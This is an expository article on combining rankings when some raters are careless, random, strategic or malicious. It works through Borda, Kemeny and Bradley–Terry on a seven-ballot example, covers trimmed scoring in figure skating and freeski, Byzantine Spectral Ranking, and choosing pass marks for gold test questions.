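# Combining rankings when some raters are careless, irrational or malicious

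## What goes wrong when rankings are combined, and the three possible responses

Rank aggregation combines several rankings of the same items into one. Hiring committees do this when members rank the applicants differently, biologists do it when they have ranked the same genes by several methods, and companies do it when they train language models on people's choices between two answers. A rater is whoever supplies the judgements, whether a voter, a juror, a worker paid by the task, or a program such as a language model.

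Raters either put all the items in order or see two at a time and pick the better one. Pairwise comparisons are easier to make, and no rater has to look at every item. A ranking of n items amounts to n(n − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons, which is six for four items and 4,950 for a hundred. A full ranking is always consistent, but a rater who compares pairs can put A above B, B above C and C above A.

Whether a rater is bad depends on what the combined ranking is for. *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2012) contrasts two views of voting. In the first, raters just want different things, and the vote is a way to find a compromise. In the second, some items really are better than others, and the vote is an attempt to infer the true ranking from raters' imperfect perceptions of it. A ranking of photographed people by age can be checked against their birth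 dates, but there is probably no correct order for the films a group of friends might watch. Essay marking is somewhere in between.

If a true ranking exists, a rater's reliability can be defined as the probability that he orders a pair of items correctly. If there is no true ranking, a rater who disagrees with everybody may only have unusual tastes, and removing him takes away his vote. In either case, an organiser can still object to an answer that does not express the rater's judgement because he did not look at the items or is lying.

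### How raters go wrong

The mildest case is an honest rater who sometimes makes mistakes. In the eighteenth century, Condorcet modelled such a rater as someone who orders any two candidates correctly with a fixed probability above one half. These mistakes are fairly harmless if they are independent, because they tend to cancel out. If each rater orders a given pair correctly 60% of the time, a majority vote among seven raters is correct 71% of the time, and one among 101 raters about 98% of the time.

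A random rater has a reliability of 0.5. His answers carry no information and favour no item in the long run, but they can easily tip a narrow majority. Crowdsourcing researchers usually call him a spammer, though they disagree about what the word covers. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, found definitions ranging from random clicking to fixed patterns repeated for speed. They examined two datasets whose organisers had kept the answers of known spammers, one of ratings of harmful language and one a survey of paid online workers. Spammers made up 19 of the 123 raters in the first (15%) and 40 of the 207 in the second (19%). Most of them answered much as everyone else did, and the few who stood out gave nearly the same answer every time. Neither dataset contains rankings, but a worker comparing pairs of items could behave similarly by always clicking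 on the left-hand one. This favours whichever items appear on the left unless the organiser shuffles the sides, in which case the worker's answers are as uninformative as random guesses.

Raters can also choose to be careless. *Algorithmic Contract Design for Crowdsourced Ranking* (Frangias, Lin and colleagues, 2023) models a worker who first decides whether the pay is worth the effort. If he makes the effort, he has some chance of being good at the task. Otherwise he is certain to be bad, because he makes up a random order of the items and answers every question to match it.

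Such a worker never contradicts himself, so a check for contradictions would miss him. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) notes that a ranking method can likewise be perfectly coherent and worthless if it shuffles the candidates and then reports every comparison consistently with that order. The paper counts contradictions as circular triads, in which a rater prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Language models produce such loops when they act as judges. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of preferences between long answers to questions, tested several models from 2024 and 2025 and reports violation rates from 4.7% for GPT-4o to 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. An honest rater who sometimes errs will also produce some loops, so a loop does not prove that a rater is useless. The term "irrational rater" covers people and programs that contradict themselves, and those that don't respond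 to pay or penalties as a scheme's designer assumed.

Malicious raters answer so as to distort the result. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) places raters on a single scale, from 1 for an ideal rater through 0 for a random one to −1 for an adversary who systematically favours the worse item. This scale understates how hard malicious raters are to deal with, because a careful saboteur would answer most questions truthfully and lie only about the pairs he cares about. Several saboteurs can also agree on their answers, or one person can open several accounts. The survey *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) describes this kind of collusion as particularly hard to handle, because many methods for combining answers assume that raters err independently.

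Strategic raters try to bring the combined ranking closer to their own preferences, and they report truthfully when that helps. They need not intend any harm. *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (Lederer, 2026) gives the example of a committee member who misreports her ranking of the applicants so that her favourite is more likely to get the job. The paper counts a manipulation as successful if the false report yields a combined ranking closer to the rater's real one than a truthful report would. It proves that, with four or more items, no rule that treats all raters alike and respects their unanimous judgements can prevent such manipulation for every number of raters.

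### Seven ballots

Suppose the true order of four items is A B C D, best first, and seven raters report the rankings below. The last column gives each report's Kendall distance from the true order, which is the number of pairs that the two rankings put in opposite order. With four items, this distance ranges from 0 to 6.

| Rater | Report | Behaviour | Kendall distance from the true order |
|---|---|---|---|
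| r1 | A B C D | honest | 0 |
| r2 | A B C D | honest | 0 |
| r3 | B A C D | honest, one pair wrong | 1 |
| r4 | A C B D | honest, one pair wrong | 1 |
| r5 | C D A B | random | 4 |
| r6 | D C B A | malicious, colluding with r7 | 6 |
| r7 | D C B A | malicious, colluding with r6 | 6 |

The organiser sees only the reports. He might find it suspicious that r6 and r7 match exactly, but then so do r1 and r2.

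The simplest way to combine the seven rankings is the Borda count. Each rater gives an item one point for every item ranked below it, so with four items, first place earns 3 points and last place earns 0. The totals are A 12, C 12, B 10 and D 8, so the best item, A, ties with the third best, C. A gets 11 of its points from the four honest raters and 1 from the other three. C gets only 5 from the honest raters, but r5 happens to rank it first and the two colluders rank it second.

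A tie like this gives a rater an opportunity to misreport his ranking strategically. If r1 reported A B D C, even though he believes C is better than D, C would fall to 11 points and A would win alone, which is a better result than the tie.

The Kemeny ranking is the order with the smallest total Kendall distance to all the reports. Of the 24 possible orders it is A C B D, with a total of 17; the true order misses by one, with 18. Peters (2026), in *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters*, describes an equivalent calculation that is easier to follow. Take each pair of items and count how many raters prefer each side. An order then pays a cost for every majority it overrides, equal to the margin of that majority, and the Kemeny ranking is the cheapest order. Here the majorities are:

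- A over B, A over C and A over D, each by 4 to 3
- C over B, by 4 to 3
- B over D, by 4 to 3
- C over D, by 5 to 2

These fit together as A C B D, so no majority needs to be overridden. But majorities can also conflict. If three raters report A B C, B C A and C A B, each is consistent, but together they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each by 2 to 1. Any ranking must then override at least one of these majorities.

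The Kemeny ranking of four items can be found by hand, but n items have n! possible orders. In July 2026, Peters proved that computing the Kemeny ranking is NP-hard even with only three rankings to combine, using an argument found by OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra. No known method is therefore guaranteed to finish in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the number of items. The Borda count needs only addition and sorting.

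*Decentralized Ranking Aggregation via Gossip* (Le Caillec, van Elst and colleagues, 2026) gives a sufficient condition for the two rules to agree. The condition, strong stochastic transitivity, requires that if A leads C and C leads D, then A leads D by at least the larger of those two leads. The seven ballots don't meet this condition. C leads D by 5 to 2, but A leads D by only 4 to 3, because r5, who was guessing, placed D above A and below C. People have long disagreed about which rule should prevail when the two differ, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* traces the disagreement back to Borda and Condorcet.

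For pairwise comparisons, especially where many pairs are missing, analysts usually turn to the Bradley–Terry model. Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929 and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised it in 1952, according to the survey by Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*. Each item i has a score $s_i$, and

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i} + e^{s_j}}.$$

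The chance that one item beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. Equal scores give each item a 50% chance, and a lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring item a 73% chance. The analyst looks for the scores that make the observed answers most probable, and at those scores each item's expected number of wins equals its actual number. So if raters have compared every pair equally often, the model orders the items by total wins, as the Borda count does. Fitted to the seven ballots, it too ties A with C, and it gives A only a 64% chance of beating D, although every honest rater ranked A above D. The model also cannot represent circular preferences, as in rock–paper–scissors, because scores on a line always imply an order.

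The Kemeny ranking has a serious argument in its favor when a true ranking exists. Conitzer and Sandholm recount that the economist H. Peyton Young showed it to be the most likely true ranking under Condorcet's model of honest error. They add that the Borda count gives the most likely true ranking under a different model of error, so choosing a rule partly means guessing how raters make mistakes. But both results assume that raters err independently and are equally reliable. Collusion between r6 and r7 violates the first assumption, and the large difference in reliability between r1 and r6 violates the second.

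In the example, the Kemeny ranking is wrong because of one pair. C beats B by 4 to 3 because r4 made an honest mistake, r5 guessed, and r6 and r7 lied. If any one of the four had ordered B and C correctly, the Kemeny ranking would have been the true order, so the two colluders could not have spoiled it without the errors of r4 and r5.

### Three responses

An organiser can try to limit the damage without finding out who caused it, by choosing a rule under which no rater or small group can move the result far. *Robust Voting Rules from Algorithmic Robust Statistics* (2021) seeks rules that estimate the true ranking accurately, run efficiently and barely move even when a large group colludes. Statisticians measure this resistance by the breakdown point, the share of raters an attacker must corrupt to make the output arbitrarily wrong. The protection depends on the reports as well as the rule,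 because a few corrupted reports are enough to change the result when the honest raters are almost evenly divided. Goibert, Calauzènes and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Consensus in Ranking Data Analysis*, give an example with four items in which corrupting less than 5% of the data reverses more than half the pairs in the Kemeny ranking.

The second response is to keep every rater but weight their answers by their estimated reliability. How much this helps depends on how reliable the raters are. Shejole and colleagues used a dataset in which 4,091 workers had made about 250,000 judgements of which of two faces was older. The plain Bradley–Terry model ordered 79.0% of pairs correctly, and their own method, which also estimates each worker's reliability, ordered 79.2% correctly. The gain was very small, but the dataset's makers had already removed workers who failed test questions. The researchers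 then added simulated bad raters, some of whom guessed, some always chose the same side, and some inverted their answers. As the share of these raters rose to as much as 44%, the plain model's ranking deteriorated substantially, while the rankings from methods that estimate reliability deteriorated much less.

Exclusion gives a rater a weight of zero. It is the easiest response to explain and the hardest to reverse. Its typical mistake is false exclusion, which means removing a competent, honest rater. Fleisig and colleagues found that common filters for spammers often removed people who merely disagreed with the majority.

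The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) used exclusion in the 2022 Eurovision Song Contest, which it runs. National juries rank the songs, and the EBU discarded the results of six of them: Azerbaijan, Georgia, Montenegro, Poland, Romania and San Marino. Euronews' *Eurovision* (2022) reported that the EBU cited irregular voting patterns and substituted scores calculated from countries with similar voting records. According to OnEurope's *ebu says more on rigged voting at 2022 eurovision*, the evidence was that the 15 other juries in the same semi-final had placed five of the six countries outside their top eight, yet four of the six had each received at least one maximum score. Romania's broadcaster protested that nobody had told it of any suspicion, that its jury had given its top marks to Moldova, and that the substitution method was opaque.

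An organiser can also combine the responses. For the 2026 contest, the EBU (2025) announced limits on how much each member of the public could vote, larger and more varied juries, and stronger technical measures to detect and prevent coordinated voting.

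## Rules that limit damage without identifying anyone

A rule can resist unidentified bad raters if it caps how far a single answer can move the result. The ordinary mean has no such cap. Suppose five judges score a performance 80, 82, 83, 84 and 86, which averages 83. If the judge who gave 83 writes 99 instead to help the performer, the mean rises to 86.2. A trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest scores and averages the others. Here it rises only from 83 to 84, and it would have risen just as far if the judge had written 87. The median trims as much as possible, leaving only the middle score.

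The judge still gains a point even though the rule drops her 99. Her score is now the highest, so the 86 that the rule would otherwise have dropped counts towards the average. Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski (2026), in *Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism*, point out that a judge who cares only about helping a favourite should therefore keep giving the top score. A judge who also cares about her reputation has a reason to give a score that the rule won't drop.

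An organiser can trim rankings in the same way, one item at a time. The true order is A B C D, and the table lists the positions each item received on the seven ballots.

| Item | Positions, best to worst | Mean | Mean without the best and worst | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 4 | 2.3 | 2.2 | 2 |
| B | 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 3 |
| C | 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2 |
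| D | 1, 1, 2, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 4 |

Trimming breaks the Borda tie between A and C but still ranks C ahead of B. Using the median instead restores the tie. The two colluders falsely rank C second and B third, and trimming keeps all four of these positions because none is extreme enough to be dropped. For C, it drops the random rater's first place and an honest rater's third place.

Guo and Kong (2025), in *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts*, worked out when trimming is the best an organiser can do. They consider a single yes-or-no question, such as whether A is better than B. The honest experts are all equally accurate, but their errors may be correlated in ways the organiser doesn't know. Of the n experts, k are malicious. They know the true answer and everyone else's reports, and they can collude. The organiser has to state a probability that the answer is yes, and wants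 the smallest error in the worst case, compared with someone who sees only the honest reports and knows how they are related. If x experts say yes, the best probability to state is

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} 0 & x \le k \\ \dfrac{x-k}{n-2k} & k < x < n-k \\ 1 & x \ge n-k. \end{cases}$$

In other words, the organiser discards k yeses and k noes and takes the share of yeses among the rest. The result holds when the error is the absolute difference between the stated probability and the truth, and when malicious experts are not too numerous. If yes and no are equally likely beforehand and an honest expert is right with probability p in either case, the condition simplifies to

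$$\frac{k}{n} \le 1 - \frac{1}{2p}.$$

The organiser can therefore tolerate up to 37.5% malicious experts if the honest ones are right 80% of the time, but only about 17% if they are right 60% of the time. At the limit, exactly half of all answers are correct if every malicious expert lies. Beyond it, the organiser does best to ignore the experts and always give the same answer. He also needs to know k, and the error grows roughly in proportion to how far off his estimate is.

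Trimming yes-or-no answers never overturns a majority, because it removes the same number from each side. On the seven ballots C beats B by 4 to 3, and dropping two answers from each side leaves 2 to 1. Both the plain mean and the trimmed mean wrongly favour C, the trimmed mean more strongly. If an organiser wants only the order of the two items, the trimmed mean gives the same result as a majority vote. Guo and Kong's experiment is consistent with this. They combined 100 honest image classifiers with malicious ones that always opposed the honest majority, and a randomised version of the trimmed mean and a simple majority vote were both right about 96% of the time.

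### Trimmed scores in skating and skiing

Figure skating has used both a median and a trimmed mean. Until 2002, the final order depended on each skater's median rank (Zitzewitz, 2012, *Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?*). A skater whom five of the nine judges put first would win even if the other four conspired to put her last, but this also meant that five conspirators could dictate the result. At the 2002 Olympics, five judges allegedly agreed in advance to put a Russian pair first.

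The International Skating Union (ISU), which governs the sport, responded by hiding which judge had given which mark. It later introduced a new scoring system, in which judges marked each element of a programme separately and a trimmed mean combined their marks. Before these reforms, judges ranked skaters from their own country 0.45 standard deviations higher than other judges did. Zitzewitz found that the total advantage of having a compatriot on the panel, including any votes that judge gained by trading, grew by about 20% once the marks were anonymous, though the change was not statistically significant. It grew slightly again under the new scoring system. The ISU changed too many things at once for these figures to isolate the effect of trimming, but they provide no evidence that it made judges fairer.

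Freeski halfpipe offers a cleaner test of whether dropping extreme scores reduces favouritism. Skiers perform tricks in a large channel of snow, and each judge gives the run one score out of 100. Until 2018 a run's result was the mean of five judges' scores. The ski federation then moved to six judges, or occasionally seven, and began dropping the highest and lowest scores. Krumer and colleagues analysed 29,383 scores from both periods. Before the change, judges scored skiers from their own country higher than the other judges did, by 0.43 points in men's events and 0.58 in women's. Afterwards the differences were −0.10 and 0.21. With controls for run quality and each judge's habits, the favouritism was statistically significant in the first period and mostly insignificant in the second.

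The official results show whose scores were deleted, which may have embarrassed judges into restraint. But one season after it began trimming, the federation also introduced an automatic alert for unusually large gaps between judges' scores, and the alert may have contributed.

Skating judges still favoured their compatriots at the 2026 Winter Olympics. Lev Akabas of Sportico found that 30 of 36 judges did so in the short programmes. On average, a skater received 1.93 more points from a compatriot than from another judge in the short programme, and 3.34 more in the long programme. In ice dance, a French couple beat an American one by 225.82 points to 224.39. The Associated Press' *Controversy with French judging* (2026) reported that the French judge had preferred the French couple by nearly eight points in the free dance, and that the Americans would have won without her scores. The ISU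 replied that a range of scores is normal and that it had full confidence in the scores given.

A judge can have this much influence because the rule trims each element separately. A judge who is slightly generous on every element may rarely give the highest mark on any of them, so her small favours add up. The ISU has also acted against individuals, suspending two Chinese judges whom it suspected of favouring Chinese skaters at the 2018 Olympics. After the suspensions, Dumoulin and Mercier developed methods for monitoring judges, described in *Accuracy and National Bias of Figure Skating Judges*.

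### How much corruption a ranking can stand

The mean has a breakdown point of zero, because one extreme value can move it arbitrarily far, while the median's is one half. Rankings need a different measure, since no ranking can be worse than the exact reverse of the right one. Goibert and colleagues therefore use a breakdown function, $\varepsilon^*(\delta)$, which is the smallest share of the ballots that an attacker must change to reverse at least a share $\delta$ of the pairs in the combined ranking.

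The Kemeny ranking of the seven ballots, A C B D, is very fragile by this measure. If r1 replaces his honest ballot with D C B A, five of the six majorities shrink or change sides, and the Kemeny ranking becomes C D B A, which reverses four of the six pairs. The majorities for A over B, A over C, A over D and B over D were all 4 to 3, so one rater switching sides was enough to reverse each of them.

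Rankings are usually most vulnerable where two items are closely matched, so Goibert and colleagues let the rule tie such items. Their method, Downward Merge, starts from the Kemeny ranking and ties neighbouring items whose order divides raters almost evenly. The organiser sets a tolerance, the furthest that any pair within a tied group may be from an even split. At each step, the method merges the group of neighbours that comes closest to the tolerance without exceeding it, and it stops when no further merger is allowed.

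In the paper's example, the ranking is A B C D, and 52% of ballots put B above C, 51% put C above D, and 70% put B above D. With a tolerance of two percentage points, the method ties B with C but can't add D, because the split between B and D is too uneven. With a tolerance of one point, it ties C with D instead. A more obvious procedure, always merging the closest pair first, would tie C with D at both tolerances and could never tie only B and C.

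Goibert and colleagues tested the method on distributions of rankings of four items. When most ballots followed one of two nearly identical rankings, allowing ties made the result much harder to overturn, and it represented the ballots almost as well. Randomly generated preferences gave similar results. Part of the gain arises because one of their measures counts no harm when an attacker turns a tie into a strict order. That measure suits an organiser who can publish ties, but one with a single job to fill must still break the tie, and an attacker can target that step. With a tolerance of ten points, the seven ballots can yield a three-way tie between A, B and C, with D last. This result is no longer wrong about B and C, but it doesn't identify the best item.

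*Robust Voting Rules from Algorithmic Robust Statistics* keeps a strict order and instead makes a strong assumption about honest raters. It supposes that their ballots follow the Mallows model, in which the probability of a ranking $\pi$ falls with its Kendall distance d from the true ranking $\pi^*$:

$$P(\pi) \propto \phi^{\,d(\pi,\pi^*)}, \qquad 0 \le \phi \le 1.$$

A small $\phi$ means that honest raters are nearly always right, and a $\phi$ of 1 means that they guess. The attacker may read all the honest ballots and then replace a share $\varepsilon$ of them, up to 10%, with whatever he likes. The rule estimates each item's true position, uses that estimate to work out how honest positions ought to vary together, and filters out variation that doesn't fit. It then repeats the process with the improved estimate. The error is at most a constant times

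$$\frac{\varepsilon \log(1/\varepsilon)}{1-\phi},$$

where the error is the square root of the summed squares of the items' displacements. A coalition's influence is thus roughly proportional to its share of the raters, and it doesn't grow with the number of items. The price is a large number of ballots, on the order of $(n/\varepsilon)^2$ before constants and logarithms. For 20 items and 5% malicious raters, that is 160,000.

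Most organisers won't need this rule even if their raters fit the model. An honest ballot typically misplaces an item by about $1/(1-\phi)$ positions. If the malicious share $\varepsilon$ is small and this error is less than $1/\varepsilon$, a majority vote on each pair already recovers the true order. With 5% malicious raters, this rule helps only when honest raters typically misplace items by 20 positions or more, which can happen only on long lists.

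An organiser can also calculate how much corruption a particular set of ballots is certain to withstand. Le Caillec and colleagues studied networks without a central organiser, in which each rater repeatedly averages figures with a neighbour until everyone arrives at the same ranking. Their guarantee applies to any rule that turns each ballot into a list of numbers, averages the lists and reads a ranking off the average. The Borda count works this way, and so does Copeland's rule, which orders items by the number of majorities they win minus the number they lose. Let L be the greatest length that a ballot's list can have as a vector, and N the number of raters. A corrupted rater can then move the average by at most 2L/N. If the average is a distance r from the nearest point at which the ranking would change, the ranking is safe while the corrupted share stays below

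$$\frac{r}{2L}.$$

On the seven ballots, A and C tie under the Borda count, so r is zero and the guarantee offers no protection. The guarantee is also pessimistic in general. In simulations with 3,000 raters and seven items, where up to 45% of the raters held the exact reverse of the true ranking, both rules withstood far more corruption than the formula guarantees. While the network was still exchanging figures, Copeland's rule began to fail at lower levels of corruption than the Borda count, but it made smaller errors later. The corrupted raters lied about their rankings but then followed the averaging procedure faithfully, which a determined saboteur might not do.

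### Byzantine Spectral Ranking

Rank Centrality, which Negahban, Oh and Shah published in 2017, is a popular method for ranking items from pairwise comparisons when many pairs are missing. It uses an imaginary walker who moves from item to item. At each step the walker picks at random an item that raters have compared with the current one, and is more likely to move there if more of those raters preferred it. An item's score is the share of time the walker spends there in the long run, which is highest for the items that win most often. If the raters follow the Bradley–Terry model, these shares are proportional to the weights $w_i = e^{s_i}$, so with enough answers the method recovers the true scores.

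Datar, Rajkumar and Augustine (2022), in *Byzantine Spectral Ranking*, showed that this stops being true when a fixed share of the raters is malicious. In their model the malicious raters know the true scores, the honest raters' answers and the method, and they coordinate, but simply voting for the worse item every time is enough. Suppose honest raters prefer the better of two items 80% of the time, so that its weight is four times the other's. If 20% of raters always choose the worse item, the better one wins only 64% of comparisons, and its weight seems to be 1.8 times the other's. If 37.5% do so, the two look equal. Recruiting more raters from the same pool doesn't help, because the malicious share stays the same. Datar and colleagues proved that for some sets of items the relative error stays above a fixed multiple of that share, however many items and raters there are. Without malicious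 raters, the error would shrink towards zero.

Their remedy is to filter the answers before running Rank Centrality. For each item, the algorithm does the following:

1. It picks k raters at random and has each of them compare the item with all d of its opponents. A win for the item counts as +1 and a loss as −1.
2. It attaches a plus or minus sign to each opponent, multiplies every rater's answers by these signs, and adds them up.
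3. It finds the median of the k totals and flags each rater whose total is far from it.
4. If it has flagged more raters than honest variation would explain, it discards their answers about this item.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 for every other combination of signs.

The signs reveal raters who push an item up against some opponents and down against others. Suppose honest raters usually say that an item loses to X and beats Y, and the colluders say the opposite. Both groups give the item one win and one loss, so both plain totals are zero. If X has a plus sign and Y a minus sign, the honest total is −2 and the colluders' total is +2.

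The median is a safe reference point as long as most of the k raters are honest, because honest totals cluster together and the median must fall among them. To avoid removal, a malicious rater has to keep its total close to the median for every combination of signs, so it can do little harm. The filter will remove some honest raters too, but the threshold in step 4 is high enough that, with high probability, the filter removes at least three malicious raters for every honest one.

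The filter removes raters only when their answers about an item would noticeably shift the calculation behind the ranking, so it can leave some malicious raters in. Datar and colleagues remark that an algorithm designed to identify malicious raters might also remove some whose lies make no difference, and would then lose their useful answers about other pairs. An organiser who only wants a good ranking can keep such raters. A rater who passes the filter may therefore still be dishonest, and failing it would be poor grounds for accusing anyone. Datar and colleagues also warn that the filter is tailored to Rank Centrality and may not suit other ranking methods.

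The guarantee applies when the malicious share is at most $(1-\epsilon)/2$ for some positive $\epsilon$, and when k is at least $18\,d_{max}/\epsilon^2$. Here $d_{max}$ and $d_{min}$ are the largest and smallest numbers of opponents that any item has, and b is the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest. With high probability the relative error in the scores is then at most

$$480\, b^{5/2} \max\left(\frac{d_{max}}{k}, \sqrt{\frac{\log k}{d_{min}}}\right).$$

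This bound shrinks towards zero as the numbers of opponents and raters grow, which plain Rank Centrality can't achieve under attack. But the constant is very large, and the method needs many more raters as the malicious share approaches one half. If no item has more than 20 opponents, k must be at least 563 when 10% of raters are malicious and 9,000 when 40% are. With 20 opponents, the method must also check about a million combinations of signs. A faster version splits the opponents into small batches and checks each batch separately, so its running time grows only with the square of the number of items.

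The thresholds in the proof are so high that the faster version would remove nobody unless there were more than $10^{21}$ items. Datar and colleagues set much lower thresholds by hand for their experiments, so the theorem doesn't cover the algorithm they tested. They simulated 200 items with 100 raters for each comparison. The table compares the estimated and true rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Each cell shows plain Rank Centrality first and the filtered version second.

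| What the malicious raters do | 10% malicious | 20% malicious | 30% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always choose the worse item | 0.94 / 0.98 | 0.72 / 0.97 | 0.15 / 0.96 |
| Follow a made-up order | 0.85 / 0.96 | 0.70 / 0.89 | 0.55 / 0.80 |
| On each pair, either behave honestly or choose the worse item, at random | 0.96 / 0.97 | 0.92 / 0.97 | 0.83 / 0.95 |
| Judge honestly, then give the opposite answer | 0.97 / 0.98 | 0.96 / 0.97 | 0.93 / 0.96 |

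When 30% of raters always chose the worse item, plain Rank Centrality put 57.5% of pairs in the right order, little better than chance, while the filtered version got 98% right. Raters who judged honestly and then reversed their answers did almost no damage to the order, even without a filter. They are wrong about close pairs about as often as honest raters are, so as long as they are a minority, they narrow every gap between items without reversing any. The filter had the most trouble with the made-up order, probably because a random order agrees with the truth on about half the pairs and so looks less unusual.

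The gains were smaller on real data. Datar and colleagues took 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, added malicious ones, and tried to recover the ranking that Rank Centrality gives for the original data. When 20% of raters were malicious and reversed this ranking, filtering raised Kendall's tau from 0.38 to 0.51. When the malicious raters followed a made-up order instead, filtering lowered tau slightly, from 0.69 to 0.65, though the results varied more than that from one trial to the next. Filtering is clearly worthwhile against a crude, coordinated attack on a large set of comparisons, but the evidence that it helps with a short list is weak.

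Rank Centrality can go wrong even if every answer is honest, because its accuracy also depends on which pairs are compared. Lee, Makur and Singh (2026), in *Entrywise Error Bounds for Spectral Ranking with Semi-Random Adversaries*, analyse an adversary who can't change any answers but can have some pairs compared more often than others. These extra comparisons can make the ranking worse. If they fall mostly within one group of items, the method's random walk tends to stay inside that group, and the method learns less reliably how the group compares with the rest. This can also happen without an adversary, such as when an organiser adds new items halfway through a project, so that the old ones have been compared with each other more often. Lee and colleagues proved that giving less weight to the over-represented pairs restores roughly the accuracy of evenly spread comparisons, provided there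 are enough of them.

### The one-half limit

Datar and colleagues also proved that no method can guarantee a good ranking once half the raters are malicious. The argument compares two cases, each with the same two equal groups of raters. In the first case, the true ranking is A B C D, the first group is honest, and the second answers as honest raters would if the truth were D C B A. In the second case, the true ranking is D C B A, the second group is honest, and the first answers as if the truth were A B C D. The organiser sees the same answers in both cases, so any method must treat them alike. No ranking is close to both truths, so every method fails at least half the time in at least one of the cases.

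Byzantine Spectral Ranking can in theory work up to this limit of one half, whereas Guo and Kong's method can tolerate only 37.5% malicious experts when the honest ones are right 80% of the time. This is because Guo and Kong's organiser asks a single question, and the malicious experts win if they and the honest experts who err outnumber those who are right. Datar and colleagues ask each rater about many pairs, so a coalition that is too small to pass for the honest majority can be detected from its pattern of answers. Once the coalition includes half the raters, this pattern no longer distinguishes it from the honest ones, and the organiser needs information from outside the crowd, such as a few comparisons whose correct answers he already knows.

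## Testing raters on comparisons with known answers

A known-answer comparison is one whose correct order the organiser already knows. Crowdsourcing platforms call these gold questions or test questions. The organiser mixes them in with the real comparisons and counts how many each rater gets right. This count estimates a rater's reliability without relying on the other raters.

### Building and hiding the tests

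Birth dates supply the correct answers when raters compare the ages of people in photographs. The organiser needs trusted judges to supply them for essays, or for answers written by language models. In *A Good Talk Does not Look Like a Summary, It Teaches You!* (2026), a study of videos that explain research papers, a language model wrote the answers to the screening questions. Two of the researchers independently checked the answers for three of the papers and settled any discrepancies by discussion.

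*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) describes two ways to get a test set. The organiser can insert prepared questions, or he can wait until the answers are in, draw some at random and judge those. If he judges afterwards, nobody can leak the tests, because they don't exist until the work is over, but he can't stop a bad rater early.

Prepared tests have to look like the other comparisons. *Test Question Best Practices*, from the large crowdsourcing platform Appen, recommends 50 to 100 tests per job and advises balancing the correct answers. Appen shows each rater a given test only once. Balance matters a good deal for pairwise comparisons. A rater who always clicks left scores eight out of ten if the correct item is on the left in eight tests, but only five if it is on the left in five, so he fails any pass mark above five.

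### Where to set the pass mark

Suppose competent raters order 80% of the test pairs correctly and random raters 50%. With ten test pairs and a pass mark of seven, a competent rater passes 88% of the time and a random one 17%. If 100 of 1,000 raters are random, the test removes 83 of them, along with 109 of the 900 competent raters. Competent raters make up 57% of those removed because there were nine times as many of them to begin with.

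The table gives the results for other tests, again for 900 competent and 100 random raters.

| Tests | Pass mark | Competent raters who pass | Random raters who pass | Competent raters removed | Random raters kept | Competent share of those removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 97% | 38% | 30 | 38 | 32% |
| 10 | 7 | 88% | 17% | 109 | 17 | 57% |
| 10 | 8 | 68% | 5% | 290 | 5 | 75% |
| 20 | 12 | 99% | 25% | 9 | 25 | 11% |
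| 20 | 14 | 91% | 6% | 78 | 6 | 45% |

The right pass mark depends on how common random raters are and on how the costs of the two errors compare. Let b be the share of random raters, p the reliability of competent ones, and c the cost of keeping a random rater divided by the cost of removing a competent one. The organiser should remove a rater who gets x of n tests right if

$$\frac{1-b}{b}\cdot\frac{p^{x}(1-p)^{n-x}}{0.5^{\,n}} < c.$$

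The left-hand side is the odds that a rater with this score is competent. If a tenth of raters are random and there are ten tests, the odds are about 15 to 1 for a rater with seven right answers, 4 to 1 for one with six, and even for one with five. The pass mark should then be six if keeping a random rater does as much harm as removing a competent one. It should be seven only if keeping a random rater does between about 4 and 15 times as much harm. If half the raters are random and the two errors are equally harmful, the pass mark should be seven, and only 13% of the raters removed are competent.

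A rater who guesses adds little noise when many raters judge each pair, but much more when only two or three do. Removing a competent rater wastes his answers and the money spent on them, and is also unfair to him if he must pass the test to be paid.

Organisers often set the pass mark at 70%. *A Good Talk Does not Look Like a Summary, It Teaches You!* required raters to get seven out of ten questions right. *MultiProSE* (2025), a dataset of Arabic texts labelled for propaganda, sentiment and emotion, required more than 70% on an entrance test of 100 texts and discarded all the work of anyone whose score later fell below 70%. These pass marks are easier to defend than a 70% pass mark for pairs, because a guesser gets about half of pairs right but far fewer questions right when each has many possible answers.

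A fixed pass mark is also harsh on honest raters of modest ability. A rater with a reliability of 0.7 gets at least seven out of ten right only 65% of the time, and one with a reliability of 0.6 only 38%, though both give useful answers.

Repeated checks make the same pass mark stricter. According to Appen's *Guide To: Test Question Settings*, a rater who drops below the minimum accuracy at any point loses access to the job, and the platform disregards all his answers. If an organiser applies a 70% minimum after every test from the tenth to the twentieth, a rater with a reliability of 0.8 keeps his access only 71% of the time, compared with 91% if the organiser checks once, after the twentieth.

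### How many tests to use

Every test question takes the place of a real comparison. *Optimal Testing for Crowd Workers* (Bragg, Mausam and Weld, 2016) reports that organisers typically use a fixed 10–30% of each worker's questions as tests, and calls this policy arbitrary and wasteful.

Liu, Steyvers and Ihler (2013), in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, worked out the best number for a related problem. Their raters estimate quantities such as prices, and each rater has a constant bias, which the organiser measures on the tests and then subtracts. If each rater gives $\ell$ answers, k of them to tests, the squared error of the final estimates is proportional to

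$$\frac{1}{\ell-k}\left(1+\frac{1}{k}\right).$$

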